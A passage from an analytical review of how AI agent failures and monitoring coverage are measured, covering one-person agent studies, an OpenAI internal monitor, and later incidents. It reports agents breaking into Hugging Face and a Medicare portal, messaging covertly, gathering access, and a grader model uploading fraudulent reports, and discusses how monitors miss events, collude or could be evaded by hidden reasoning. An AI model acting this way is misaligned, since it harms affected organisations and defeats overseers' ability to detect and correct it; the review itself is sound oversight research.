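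### Failures that could not enter the study

Wu reports that unit tests discovered about zero percent of the incidents. Wu acknowledges that this follows from the entry rule, because a fault that the tests caught never became a silent incident. The October study omits this caveat when it summarizes the finding. To estimate how well the tests work, Wu would need to know how many faults they stopped. If they had stopped a hypothetical 500 in those eight weeks, they would have caught 96% of 522 faults, and the reported share would still be about zero.

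The entry rule also makes the silences look shorter than they are. The recorded ones lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, but a failure that was still silent in June could not appear in the data, and nobody knows how many such failures there are. Statisticians call this truncation. Wu calls the silence times right-censored, but that term applies when a researcher knows that an unresolved case exists and can enter it as, say, "at least 40 days".

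The effect can be large. Suppose failures begin at a steady rate over 90 days, roughly as long as the system had been running by June. Suppose also that they stay silent for 90 days on average, with the same chance of discovery each day. By the end of the 90 days, people would have found only 37% of the failures, and those would have been silent for an average of 25 days.

Wu later found a failure that the June study had missed. For about five months, two jobs had saved notes using options that the note-saving program did not recognise. The program replaced each note's content with the name of the first option and reported success. The 327 resulting notes went into the weekly reviews and nightly summaries.

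Wu discovered this on 28 September while checking something unrelated, after noticing that a count that should have been positive was zero. The failure must have begun around the end of April, well before the study ended. It lasted more than twice as long as the longest silence in the June data.

The count of 22 also depends on how closely someone was looking. Wu estimates that roughly 70% of the incidents were found because a person looked at the system's output as a user would. If that means 15 of the 22, the exact interval is 45% to 86%. That person was the owner, who set aside half an hour a week to do this, and Wu accepts that this attention may be unusual. A less attentive owner might have missed many of these incidents, leaving them out of the study. If only the other seven had been found, the system would have appeared about three times as reliable.

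The October data suggest that the owner did more than spot false or shallow text. Wu labelled 24 incidents, including the original 22, and found that 16 had produced no faulty text for a user to read, so the owner could have found at most eight by reading. If the owner found about 15, at least seven must have been noticed some other way, most plausibly because an expected message did not arrive.

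In one such failure in early April, Wu writes, three jobs lost their settings and sent WhatsApp notifications to a placeholder phone number for three days. All the tests and rules passed, but a user noticed that no alerts about new papers had arrived. Software can detect a missing message much more easily than a false one, for instance by requiring confirmation of each delivery. Some of the 70% may therefore reflect the lack of a simple delivery check more than any special human ability.

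### The author's roles and the public record

Wu designed, owns and operates the system, and directed the research. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped build the system and its checks, co-wrote the postmortems, compiled the figures and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu and Claude also classified the incidents. Nobody else classified them independently, so the study has no measure of agreement between observers.

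Wu estimates that others might dispute whether two or three of the incidents were silent. The judgments in the self-audit could also change. For example, if an outside reader rejected two of the 13 blocked incidents, the result would fall to 11 of 15, or 73%, with an interval of 45% to 92%.

Wu published 22 failures despite a developer's obvious reason to hide them. A more likely source of bias is that Wu has also released the governance engine for others to use, and a high blocking rate makes it more attractive. The AI collaborator adds a different risk, because a language model can write a convincing explanation of a failure even when the explanation is wrong. Wu warns that the collaborator tends to jump from symptoms to plausible fixes, and describes a series of five fixes for a problem that only required copying one file. Partly for this reason, Wu requires a diagram of the full chain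 of causes before any fix.

Even the length of the system's history is unclear. On 5 April, Wu wrote of "12 months of production operation", but the June study dates continuous production from early March. The two accounts may use different starting points, but an incident rate for the period up to 5 April would differ by a factor of about twelve depending on which one is used.

The postmortems, code and checks are public, as is an inventory linking the figures to their sources. Outsiders can recount the incidents, reclassify them, measure how far they agree and plant their own violations. Wu has already corrected one count by checking a draft of the October study against the repository. The draft listed eight silent failures of the observer itself, and Wu found two more in the repository's change history.

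Even if the postmortems were published, outside readers would still depend heavily on accounts written by Wu and Claude, who reconstructed two of the early incidents after the fact. The postmortems would also leave out failures that nobody noticed or wrote up. Wu could fill part of this gap in future by recording, in one line each, every fault that a test or check stops. Readers could then estimate the share of known faults that the safeguards catch.

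## A record of 118 agent failures, five of them replayed

A list of failures and fixes does not show whether the fixes worked. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) listed 118 agent failures from his own system, then reran five of the failed tasks with and without the fix he had added at the time. On a current model, only one of the five failures recurred without its fix.

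The developer keeps his job applications, language study and personal paperwork in one git repository, a folder of text files and small scripts with a complete history of changes. Three AI agent tools edit it daily under shared rules. The study covers the six weeks from 4 September to 15 October 2026. His policy was to log every failure that might recur and respond with a written rule or code, but he added or edited a rule for only 23 of the 118 failures and changed code or configuration for 38. For the other 57, he only corrected the affected file.

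### How he built the ledger

The developer drew the failures from the change history, the project's logs, two audits of the documentation and his diary. A keyword filter and the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked out the candidates. The model also recorded each one's category, its fix and whether a failure of the same kind happened again. He did not measure how many failures the keyword filter missed.

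A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified every incident again without seeing the earlier labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two coders on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.65 for the category of failure and 0.89 for the type of fix. Opus worked from summaries that Sonnet had written, so an error in a summary would have affected both sets of labels. It used the original records only to judge recurrence, on a random sample of 30 incidents, where kappa was 0.56. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi settled all 49 disagreements himself.

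The third column of this table leaves out 35 failures that he found on 14 October, when he ran two audits of the whole repository.

| Category | All failures | Without the audit day | Recurred | Did not recur | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 48 (41%) | 13 (16%) | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 (17%) | 20 (24%) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Runtime or provider failure | 14 (12%) | 14 (17%) | 4 | 1 | 9 |
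| Other | 14 (12%) | 14 (17%) | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Sync and concurrency | 6 (5%) | 6 (7%) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 (5%) | 6 (7%) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Rule violation | 4 (3%) | 4 (5%) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Secret or privacy risk | 4 (3%) | 4 (5%) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Malformed output or crash | 2 (2%) | 2 (2%) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 118 | 83 | 39 | 8 | 71 |

Whether the failure recurred is unknown for 71 of the 118 incidents. A failure counted as not recurring only after seven days without a repeat, and for 53 incidents the study ended too soon to tell. For the other 18, there was no evidence either way. Of the 47 failures with known outcomes, 39 recurred, or 83%. That figure is probably too high, because a recurrence can be recorded the next day but a non-recurrence takes a week to establish. Across all 118, the share that recurred could be anywhere from 33% to 93%.

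The two categories most relevant to safety, destructive actions and risks to secrets or privacy, have only ten incidents between them. Two recurred, three did not, and it is unknown whether the other five did. The ledger also has no count of the tasks the agents attempted, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate for any category from it.

### How the search shaped the counts

Stale documentation is text that no longer matches the files it describes. It causes trouble because agents act on it. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), current training leads models to treat descriptions of the code as instructions. Stale documentation is the largest category in the ledger, with 48 of 118 failures, but only because of the audit day. The two audits found 38 stale statements, which he logged as 35 failures. Without those 35, the category ranks fourth,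 with 13 of 83 failures.

Neither share is a good estimate of how common the problem is, because he searched the whole repository for only one kind of failure. An equally thorough search for wrong facts might have put that category first.

The audit day also explains most of the missing outcomes. He logged those 35 failures one day before the study ended, and they are almost certainly the 35 in that category whose recurrence is unknown. The other 13 all recurred, but he reports that each new check stopped the form of staleness it covered and that a different form appeared within one to nine days. Whether a new form counts as a recurrence depends on how broadly he defines "the same kind".

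The ledger omits mistakes he corrected in conversation unless they also left a log entry or a commit (a saved change). It is therefore more likely to miss slips in the agents' behaviour than stale text, which stays in the files until someone finds it. An operator who interrupts agents early would also record fewer failures than one who lets them finish, even if the agents were equally error-prone.

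The number of dangerous actions depends on what counts as one. A guard program inspects each shell command before it runs. In 74 recorded sessions, it blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four attempts to force-push, which can overwrite shared history. The ledger lists only six destructive or risky actions for the whole study. The developer extracted only counts from these sessions to protect private data, so readers cannot tell how many of the 17 blocks prevented a loss. The guard also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, and it missed destructive resets that had extra options before the word "reset".

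### Real errors and planted ones

Since the audits had found most of the stale documentation, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi measured how much a single audit would find. He copied the repository as it stood just before three commits that corrected 47 stale statements, then planted 20 errors in the copy. Three Claude models each audited the copy three times. The table's last column shows the total number of real errors an operator would estimate by dividing the number of real errors found by the fraction of planted errors found.

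| Model | Recall on 47 real errors | Recall on 20 planted errors | Real errors found per audit | Estimated total of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% | 12.3 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% | 23.3 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% | 19.3 | 23 |

Even with the best of these auditors, the operator would have expected about 29 stale statements, but there were 47. Opus did worse than Sonnet on the real errors, possibly because it delegated the file reading to Haiku helpers.

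Part of the gap comes from the kinds of error he planted. Seventeen of the 20 were mismatches such as a wrong schedule, a wrong count or a path to a missing file, and the audits found 84% of these. They found only 33% of the other three, which were two false descriptions of what a script does and one outdated deadline. Planting more of these harder kinds would have lowered the score even with the same auditor.

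The mix of kinds can't explain the whole gap. Of the 47 real errors, 37 also contradicted another current file. Even if every real error the audits found had been among these 37, the average recall on them would be just under 50%. A likely reason is that weeks of daily use and a set of automatic checks had already removed many of the easy real errors, while the planted errors had been through neither. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) explains that estimating recall from planted errors assumes they are as hard to detect as a program's own faults.

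The recall figure for real errors may be too high. An earlier audit by a language model had found 22 of the 47, so that part of the list is biased toward errors that such audits can find. The nine new audits also found nine genuine stale statements that were missing from the list.

Running the same audit again helped less than its average recall would suggest. Three Sonnet audits together found 30 of the 47 real errors, but three independent audits with 50% recall would find about 41. All nine audits missed the same 12 errors. If their misses had been independent, all nine would probably have missed at most one error in common. Almost everything the audits reported was correct, with eight false alarms in nine runs, so an operator can trust the errors they report but can't assume they found every error.

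### Running five failures again

For the replay, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose five past failures, each with a clear task that had triggered it and a fix he could apply on its own. For each failure, he made two copies of the repository, both isolated from the original. One was in the state just before the fix, and the other differed only in having the fix added. Both had the same neutral commit message, so the agent could not tell from the history which copy it was in. He then ran the original task three times in each copy on Claude Sonnet 5.5, for 30 runs in total.

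The record of Meiklejohn's merge gate lacked this comparison. The agent, task and files are the same, so any difference in outcome comes from the fix or from chance.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix | Did the runs test the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old skill counts in documents after adding a skill | Automatic check before a commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 (one run declined) | Yes |
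| Quoting a decision that a later log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Writing an em-dash in a cover letter | Automatic check before a commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No, the agent wrote no em-dash |
| Running a git reset that wipes unsaved notes | Guard on shell commands | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No, the agent never tried the command |
| Estimating at least twice the real run time | Written rule | Declined | Declined | No, the agent declined the task |

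Seven of the 30 runs ended in refusals. These came from a skill, which is a file of instructions that an agent opens for a particular kind of task. In this case, its instructions are to put off inessential work when a deadline is near. The copies held old files, but the agents read the current date from the computer's clock, so deadlines looked closer than they had been when the failures happened. He suggests giving future replays a false clock.

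He repeated two of the tasks on other models.

| Model | Em-dash, no check | Em-dash, with check | Estimate, no rule | Estimate, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Declined | Declined |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

In one of the Sonnet 5 runs with the check, the agent drafted a letter containing an em-dash. The check rejected the commit, and the agent removed the dash.

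### What three runs can show

The strongest result is for the skill counts, where the failure occurred in 3 of 3 runs without the check and 0 of 2 with it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. There are ten ways to choose which three of five runs fail, and only one puts all three in the copy without the check, so p = 0.10. If the third run with the check had also succeeded, the result would have been perfect for three runs in each copy, but p would have been 0.05, which only just reaches the usual threshold, and only in a one-sided test.

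What happened in the runs is better evidence than the p-value. In the runs with the check, the agent first tried to commit the old counts. The check rejected the commit and printed the lines to correct, and the agent corrected them. The agent therefore made the mistake all five times it did the task. The check compares the written counts with the files on disk, so it should reject the same mistake every time. Similarly, one planted violation was enough to show whether one of Wu's checks could fire. How often agents make this mistake on other tasks remains uncertain.

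Three runs without a failure are much weaker evidence. Solving (1 − p)^3 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. Sonnet 5.5 avoided quoting the reversed decision in all three runs without the rule, but a model that makes this mistake more than half the time could produce the same result. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi states that three runs per condition cannot show that a failure is gone.

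The same caution applies to his finding that the rule on time estimates made no difference to Sonnet 4.5. The exact 95% interval for 2 of 3 runs is 9% to 99%. The counts could have been equal even if the rule prevented most overestimates or caused some, so this finding does not meet the definition of an informative null result.

In the em-dash and reset tasks, the agent never attempted the behavior that the fix was meant to stop. Both copies of the em-dash task also kept a written ban on em-dashes, so the runs don't show whether the model would avoid them without being told. In all six runs of the reset task, the agent examined the unsaved notes and saved them to a separate file. Because it never attempted the forbidden command, the guard could not have affected the results, and the six runs can be pooled. They give an upper bound of 39% on how often this model would try the reset in the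 same situation, which is far too high to justify removing a guard against data loss. The developer could have tested the guard without a model by sending it the forbidden command in several forms, which would also have shown which forms it missed.

### Do rules outlive the failures behind them?

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that rules can stay in place after newer models have stopped making the mistakes that led to them. This mattered in practice because his rule text had grown from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days, and it started growing again after he cut it by about a third. Nothing in the system showed when a rule had become unnecessary.

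His direct evidence is thin. Only the task about the reversed decision removed a written rule and gave the agent a real chance to make the mistake, and it tested one rule with one prompt in three runs. The tests on other models add little. The two older Claude models wrote em-dashes in 2 of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini wrote none in 12. If all the models were equally likely to use em-dashes, both letters with em-dashes would come from the older models about one time in four.

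The original failures also happened on Claude Opus models and in another company's tool, but the main replay used Claude Sonnet. If a failure does not recur, newer models may no longer make it, Sonnet may never have been prone to it, or the reconstructed task may have left out a detail it depends on. Running the task on the original model first would help separate these explanations. If the failure did not recur there either, the problem would probably be the reconstruction.

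Other sources support the claim better. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended long tasks early as it approached the limit on how much text it could hold. The developers had it clear its working text periodically. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent no longer ended tasks early, and the resets had become "dead weight". *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) reports a larger test of rules and skills, in which one set raised the success rate by 66.7 percentage points on Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 5.6 on the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, with an interval that included zero.

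Some rules keep their value as models improve. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that older and newer generations of models gained about equally from an added project rule. Most of the gain came from rules that named a command or file path missing from the earlier instructions. Even a better model can't know an arbitrary local fact that nobody has told it, so such rules should stay useful longer than corrections of general habits. The distinction is imperfect, because Giampieri's rules also described local conventions and Sonnet 5 followed most of them without being told.

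For safety rules, the greater danger is removing one that only looks unnecessary. In *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) took twelve sets of instructions for agents that control devices such as cameras. They deleted every clause whose removal did not hurt performance on permitted tasks, which was over 94% of the clauses. They then requested the same actions with one condition unmet, such as a resident's consent to a camera stream. GPT-5.6-sol carried out none of 108 such requests with the full instructions, but 43 with the shortened ones. Across the four models tested, every shortened set led to unauthorised actions. The trials were simulated, but the method would have the same flaw anywhere, because tasks in which everyone has consented cannot show whether a consent rule is needed.

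Model upgrades make old logs a poor guide to both failures and clean runs. If an operator adds a rule in the same week as an upgrade and a failure stops, the operator cannot tell from the log alone which change stopped it. If a log contains 1,000 clean runs, 900 of them on the previous model, only the last 100 count unless the operator has evidence that the new model behaves the same way. The upper bound on the event rate is then 3% instead of 0.3%. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model version led to each rule and setting a date to retest the rule.

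Such tests can be cheap. The 30 main runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 at standard prices for model use, or 12 cents each. At that price, 29 clean runs of one task without its rule would cost about $3.40 and bring the upper bound below 10%, while 299 would cost about $35 and bring it below 1%. These figures leave out the time he spent choosing failures, rebuilding the old states and checking results.

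### Two other one-person studies

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi designed the logging policy, wrote most of the fixes, picked the failures to replay and approved the answer key for the audits. Hua (2026) reports similar limits in *Beyond the Agent Harness*, which describes a system that organises coding agents across six projects. One person designed, operated and evaluated that system. Its main repository covers about four weeks, and Hua warns that some failures may have gone unrecorded. For 10 of 18 incidents, the records do not show which safeguard should have caught the problem.

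Hua's study also gives a reason to be cautious about agreement between AI coders. Two models from the same family classified 20 published incidents, with kappa between 0.86 and 0.93. But in half of the 60 comparisons, they agreed only that the description was too incomplete to classify. Hua adds that models from one family may make the same errors, a risk that also applies to the two Claude models that classified the 118 failures.

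Unlike the ledger, Helwig's *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) gives a denominator for its failures. His memory system for a coding agent records every run of its small automatic programs, including uneventful ones, and counted 85 failures in 78,933 runs. But he never ran the project without the system for comparison, and newer models, better tools and his own experience could all have improved the results over the project's eight months. Helwig also judged the relevance of the system's warnings himself, with no independent rater.

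Helwig has registered a plan to switch off parts of the system for two weeks at a time. For the health check, he notes that failures are rare enough that "a quiet fortnight proves nothing". His rule is less cautious for the warnings the system gives when the agent is about to rebuild something that already exists. The test would withhold these warnings but still log them. If at least five were withheld and no repeated work followed, he would treat the claimed benefit as refuted. With exactly five, the agent could still be repeating work in up to 45% of such cases.

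## OpenAI's coding-agent monitor and the incidents that followed

The one-person projects described so far had too few runs to put a tight limit on how often rare events happen. OpenAI has far more data. In March 2026 it published an account of the monitor it runs on the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs over five months, and that no real conversation triggered its highest severity level. OpenAI meant that level for rare, serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model works covertly toward a goal of its own.

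Less than four months later, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the servers of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI has since published other cases of agents acting without permission, mostly from May or June. A reader could fairly wonder whether the March figures were wrong.

### What the monitor counted

The monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. After a session ends, it reads the full conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and its tool calls. Within 30 minutes it gives any suspicious session a category and a severity, and people investigate the cases that look serious. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from custom or local set-ups, was not monitored.

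About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. If "tens of millions" means at least ten million runs, that is at most about one run in 10,000. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, and an alert is only a reason to look, so this figure is not an incident rate. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who use a similar monitor, warns that a flag does not establish that the agent disobeyed and that the monitor can miss problems.

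The alerts were still useful. One case led OpenAI to rewrite an instruction that had encouraged agents to work around a restriction, and similar incidents became less frequent, though they did not stop. OpenAI needed only a real example of the problem to justify that change, not an estimate of how many others the monitor had missed. But the claim of zero cases at the highest level depends heavily on that estimate.

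### What zero rules out

With no top-severity events in ten million runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 per million, or one run in 3.3 million. This assumes the monitor detects every such event. If it misses some, the bound has to be divided by the monitor's recall, as in the first section.

| Recall for top-severity events | Upper bound on the rate | Events expected in ten million runs at that rate |
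|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 per million | 3 |
| 50% | 0.6 per million | 6 |
| 10% | 3 per million | 30 |
| 1% | 30 per million | 300 |

The last column would be the same for a hundred million runs, because the number of events that could have gone undetected is always about three divided by recall. A longer clean record lowers only the bound on the rate. For scheming, the number of undetected events may matter more than the rate, since one successful attempt could do great harm.

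OpenAI acknowledged in March that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real use. Its best evidence came from a separate, synthetic evaluation in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. The monitor achieved a perfect score, but OpenAI noted that this exercise is easier than real monitoring in several respects.

A perfect score shows that the monitor can recognise sabotage, and Wu had no such evidence for the 67 empty checks. But the score is a poor guide to what share of real cases the monitor would catch. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's auditors found far fewer real errors than planted ones, even though nobody had tried to hide the real ones.

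Recall at the highest severity level also depends on two steps, detecting the behaviour and grading it correctly. If the monitor detected 90% of top-severity events and graded half of those correctly, its recall at that level would be 45%. The other events it detected could be among the moderate alerts. Grading would be hardest for a plan spread over many sessions, each of which looked minor on its own.

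Only 0.1% of the traffic is unmonitored, but the risk it carries may not be small. Out of ten million runs, 0.1% is 10,000. A hundred top-severity events among them would bring the overall rate to 10 per million, more than thirty times the bound for perfect recall. Staff who build custom set-ups may well do the most unusual work, so the operator can't assume that the unmonitored runs resemble the others.

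The bound also does not apply to new models. If the tendency to scheme varies between versions, the relevant sample size is the number of versions. If, hypothetically, there were five versions and none schemed, the upper bound on the share of versions that scheme would still be 45%.

### The match with employee reports

OpenAI also said that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. This comparison is the only evidence in the March account about recall on real cases, and it applies the same idea as capture-recapture, which Theodoro used to estimate missing log entries.

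If employees report n₁ incidents, the monitor flags n₂, and m are on both lists, the monitor's estimated recall is m/n₁ and the estimated total number of incidents is n₁ × n₂ / m. These estimates assume that employees and the monitor detect incidents independently.

A full match means that m equals n₁, so the estimated recall is 100% and the estimated number of missed incidents is zero. Confidence in these estimates depends on the number of reports. The lowest recall r compatible with n matches out of n satisfies r^n = 0.05.

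| Employee reports, all flagged by the monitor | Lower 95% limit on recall |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 300 | 99% |

Ten matches out of ten would therefore show only that recall is above about 74%. If a claim of a full match doesn't include the number of reports, readers can't tell which row applies.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, because employees and the monitor are both likely to notice blatant misbehaviour and miss quiet misbehaviour. Suppose there are 100 incidents, half blatant and half quiet. Employees report ten blatant incidents and no quiet ones, while the monitor flags all 50 blatant incidents and five quiet ones. Every employee report matches a flag, so the estimated recall is 100% and the estimated total is 55 × 10 / 10 = 55. The true recall is 55%, and the estimated total omits the 45 incidents the monitor missed.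 More reports would not correct the estimate if employees still reported only blatant incidents.

The match could also be partly circular. If OpenAI's staff adjusted the monitor after reading employee reports, it should flag those cases, just as Wu's new checks should block the failures that prompted them. A fair comparison would use only reports that arrived after the last adjustment.

The monitor flagged everything employees reported, but this match is no evidence of how well it catches the worst behaviour. It gave no real conversation its highest severity rating, so it must have rated every reported case lower. By its own ratings, the comparison included no top-severity events, so recall for them could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

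### Readers' objections

In an online discussion of the March account, one reader asked why OpenAI used its latest model to monitor itself, since a model that had started to scheme might decide not to report it. The OpenAI researcher who had shared the account agreed that this was a concern and that the company had to look for collusion and measure it. The researcher thought the most powerful models were still the best main monitors for now. OpenAI also checks every run several times with different monitors, including older models.

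Several monitors are better than one only to the extent that they miss different things. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's nine audits missed many of the same things. OpenAI could measure the overlap among its own monitors by giving them all the same planted cases and counting the ones that every monitor misses.

Another reader said that employee reports were a low bar and asked how the monitor performed against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher answered that a model would first have to plan such an attack, and that the monitor should catch the planning because current models reason openly and seem unable to control what they write in their reasoning. The researcher added that testing the monitor against deliberate evasion was a high priority.

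The Hugging Face incident supports part of this answer, because the agents wrote freely about what they were doing, including their doubts about whether it was allowed. The answer would not hold for a model that learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, or if no monitor were running.

In a third exchange, a reader questioned OpenAI's statement that it had seen no evidence of motivations beyond the original task, such as self-preservation. The reader thought the published examples supported only the narrower claim that the models had no goals extending past the end of the session. The researcher agreed that the point was about short-sighted goals and that OpenAI could have phrased it better. One reader also worried that future models could learn from the published coverage figures how closely OpenAI watches them. The researcher thought it was more important to make such monitoring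 normal across the industry.

### The incidents OpenAI published later

OpenAI's public list of incidents grew partly because outsiders had found one. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. It published the first six reports under that framework within two weeks, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

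By 16 October the list had 19 cases, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that most occurred in May or June but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI marked two of the four cases added that week as critical.

The 19 published cases are a selection from a total that nobody outside OpenAI knows. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in late September. If 10,000 of those were OpenAI's, the published cases would be about 0.2% of them. Many of the episodes may be trivial or duplicates, so the small share does not in itself suggest concealment. But 19 is only the number of cases reported, so dividing it by the number of runs would not give an incident rate.

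### Fifty-four days to find a breach

One of the most serious cases involved an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. An agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on 18 June. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

The breach triggered no alarm at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents released in parliament, reports that OpenAI found it during a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Stored logs made that review possible. The table compares this incident with the break-in at Hugging Face.

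| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 18 June | 11 July |
| OpenAI detects the activity | 11 August | 19 July |
| OpenAI tells the affected organisation | 9 September | By 21 July |
| First public statement | 24 September, by the Australian government | 16 July, by Hugging Face |

The Medicare breach went undetected for 54 days. OpenAI then took 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government revealed the breach to the public 98 days after it happened.

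A lag this long could distort a count. If each undetected event had the same chance of discovery every day and stayed hidden for 54 days on average, a count published at the end of a five-month period would include about two thirds of that period's events, and only 23% of those from its last 30 days. The March monitor reported within half an hour, so this correction applies only to events it failed to flag or never processed. Five months with no later search is a short time for those events to be discovered.

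The trouble in the Hugging Face case began well before the break-in, so discovery took longer than it first appears. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised messages between agents to 12 May, 68 days before the alert that led to the discovery. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the response to a related outage in early July did not know about the messages or did not understand what they meant. Recall therefore depends on people as well as software, because someone may see an event without recognising it as one, or recognise it without telling the person who keeps the count.

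### Do the incidents contradict the March claim?

The later incidents mostly don't contradict OpenAI's March claim, which covered only coding agents in ordinary internal use up to that month. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the Medicare breach took place during training and evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in took place during evaluations of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. The main model involved was an internal research model whose training began in May or June.

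OpenAI states that its monitors of written reasoning did not run on the evaluations in question, so the March monitor could not have caught the break-in. The break-in is therefore not evidence that the monitor has low recall.

In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The model can therefore have a low rate in ordinary use and a high one in evaluations, so the summer's incidents are not a sound basis for estimating how often staff coding agents misbehave.

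An incident would contradict the March account only if it happened in monitored coding work during the five months the account covers and deserved the highest severity rating. Of the 19 cases, only the January one could be early enough, assuming the five months ended shortly before publication. A case labeled "critical" on OpenAI's list would not necessarily have deserved the monitor's highest rating, because the company may use a different scale for published incidents.

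The March account can still mislead a reader who takes it as evidence about OpenAI's agents in general. Its 99.9% coverage figure applied only to internal coding traffic and excluded the billions of training and evaluation runs. Those runs included some of the newest models and some of the weakest safeguards, so the company's most careful counting covered comparatively safe activity.

In August, OpenAI described the monitoring before the incident as covering "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use, which sounds like much less than the March figure of 99.9%. The two descriptions may refer to different totals, for example if the March figure left out some kinds of tool. Coverage may also have fallen as use grew. An operator can prevent this confusion by publishing the number of monitored runs and the total number of runs each month.

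The zero cases in March and the 19 in October do not form a trend. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It has also searched old logs and begun publishing what it finds. Each of these changes would raise the count even if the agents behaved as before.

The finding that agents showed no motivation beyond the task has held up less well than the count of zero. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and information for the group. The incident involved different models, so it does not refute what OpenAI observed in March, but it is a reason not to assume that the next model will behave like the last one.

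OpenAI is more confident about its current monitor, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it also says that, while reviewing the incident, it used hindsight to improve the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, the result is partly circular. Running the pre-incident version on the same transcripts would better test what monitoring could have done in July.

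One later case gives some support for distrusting AI monitors. Forlini reports that on 6 October, a model OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. OpenAI detected the attempt, and grading answers is a different job from watching for misconduct. Still, an operator who relies on one model to judge another needs some way to check the first model's judgments.

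### Outside investigators

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident while its own inquiry was still under way, which few developers have done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days on the company's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

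OpenAI set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July. It said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to an internal service and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These limits are sensible for studying the attack, but they leave out the unauthorised messages in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until 19 July. Those periods would best show how OpenAI missed the early signs and how long it took to react.

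The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's handling of the incident, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the claim that the current monitor would have raised an alarm a day early.

Within the investigation's scope, access improved over three visits. The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, each the full record of one agent's run, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample could help explain how the attack worked, but it couldn't be used to estimate how many agents took part because it favoured those that did. After the investigators pointed out the limits of their data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule. These came from every agent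 run in the relevant evaluations between 7 and 13 July whose record mentioned the main message board, a makeshift channel the agents used to communicate.

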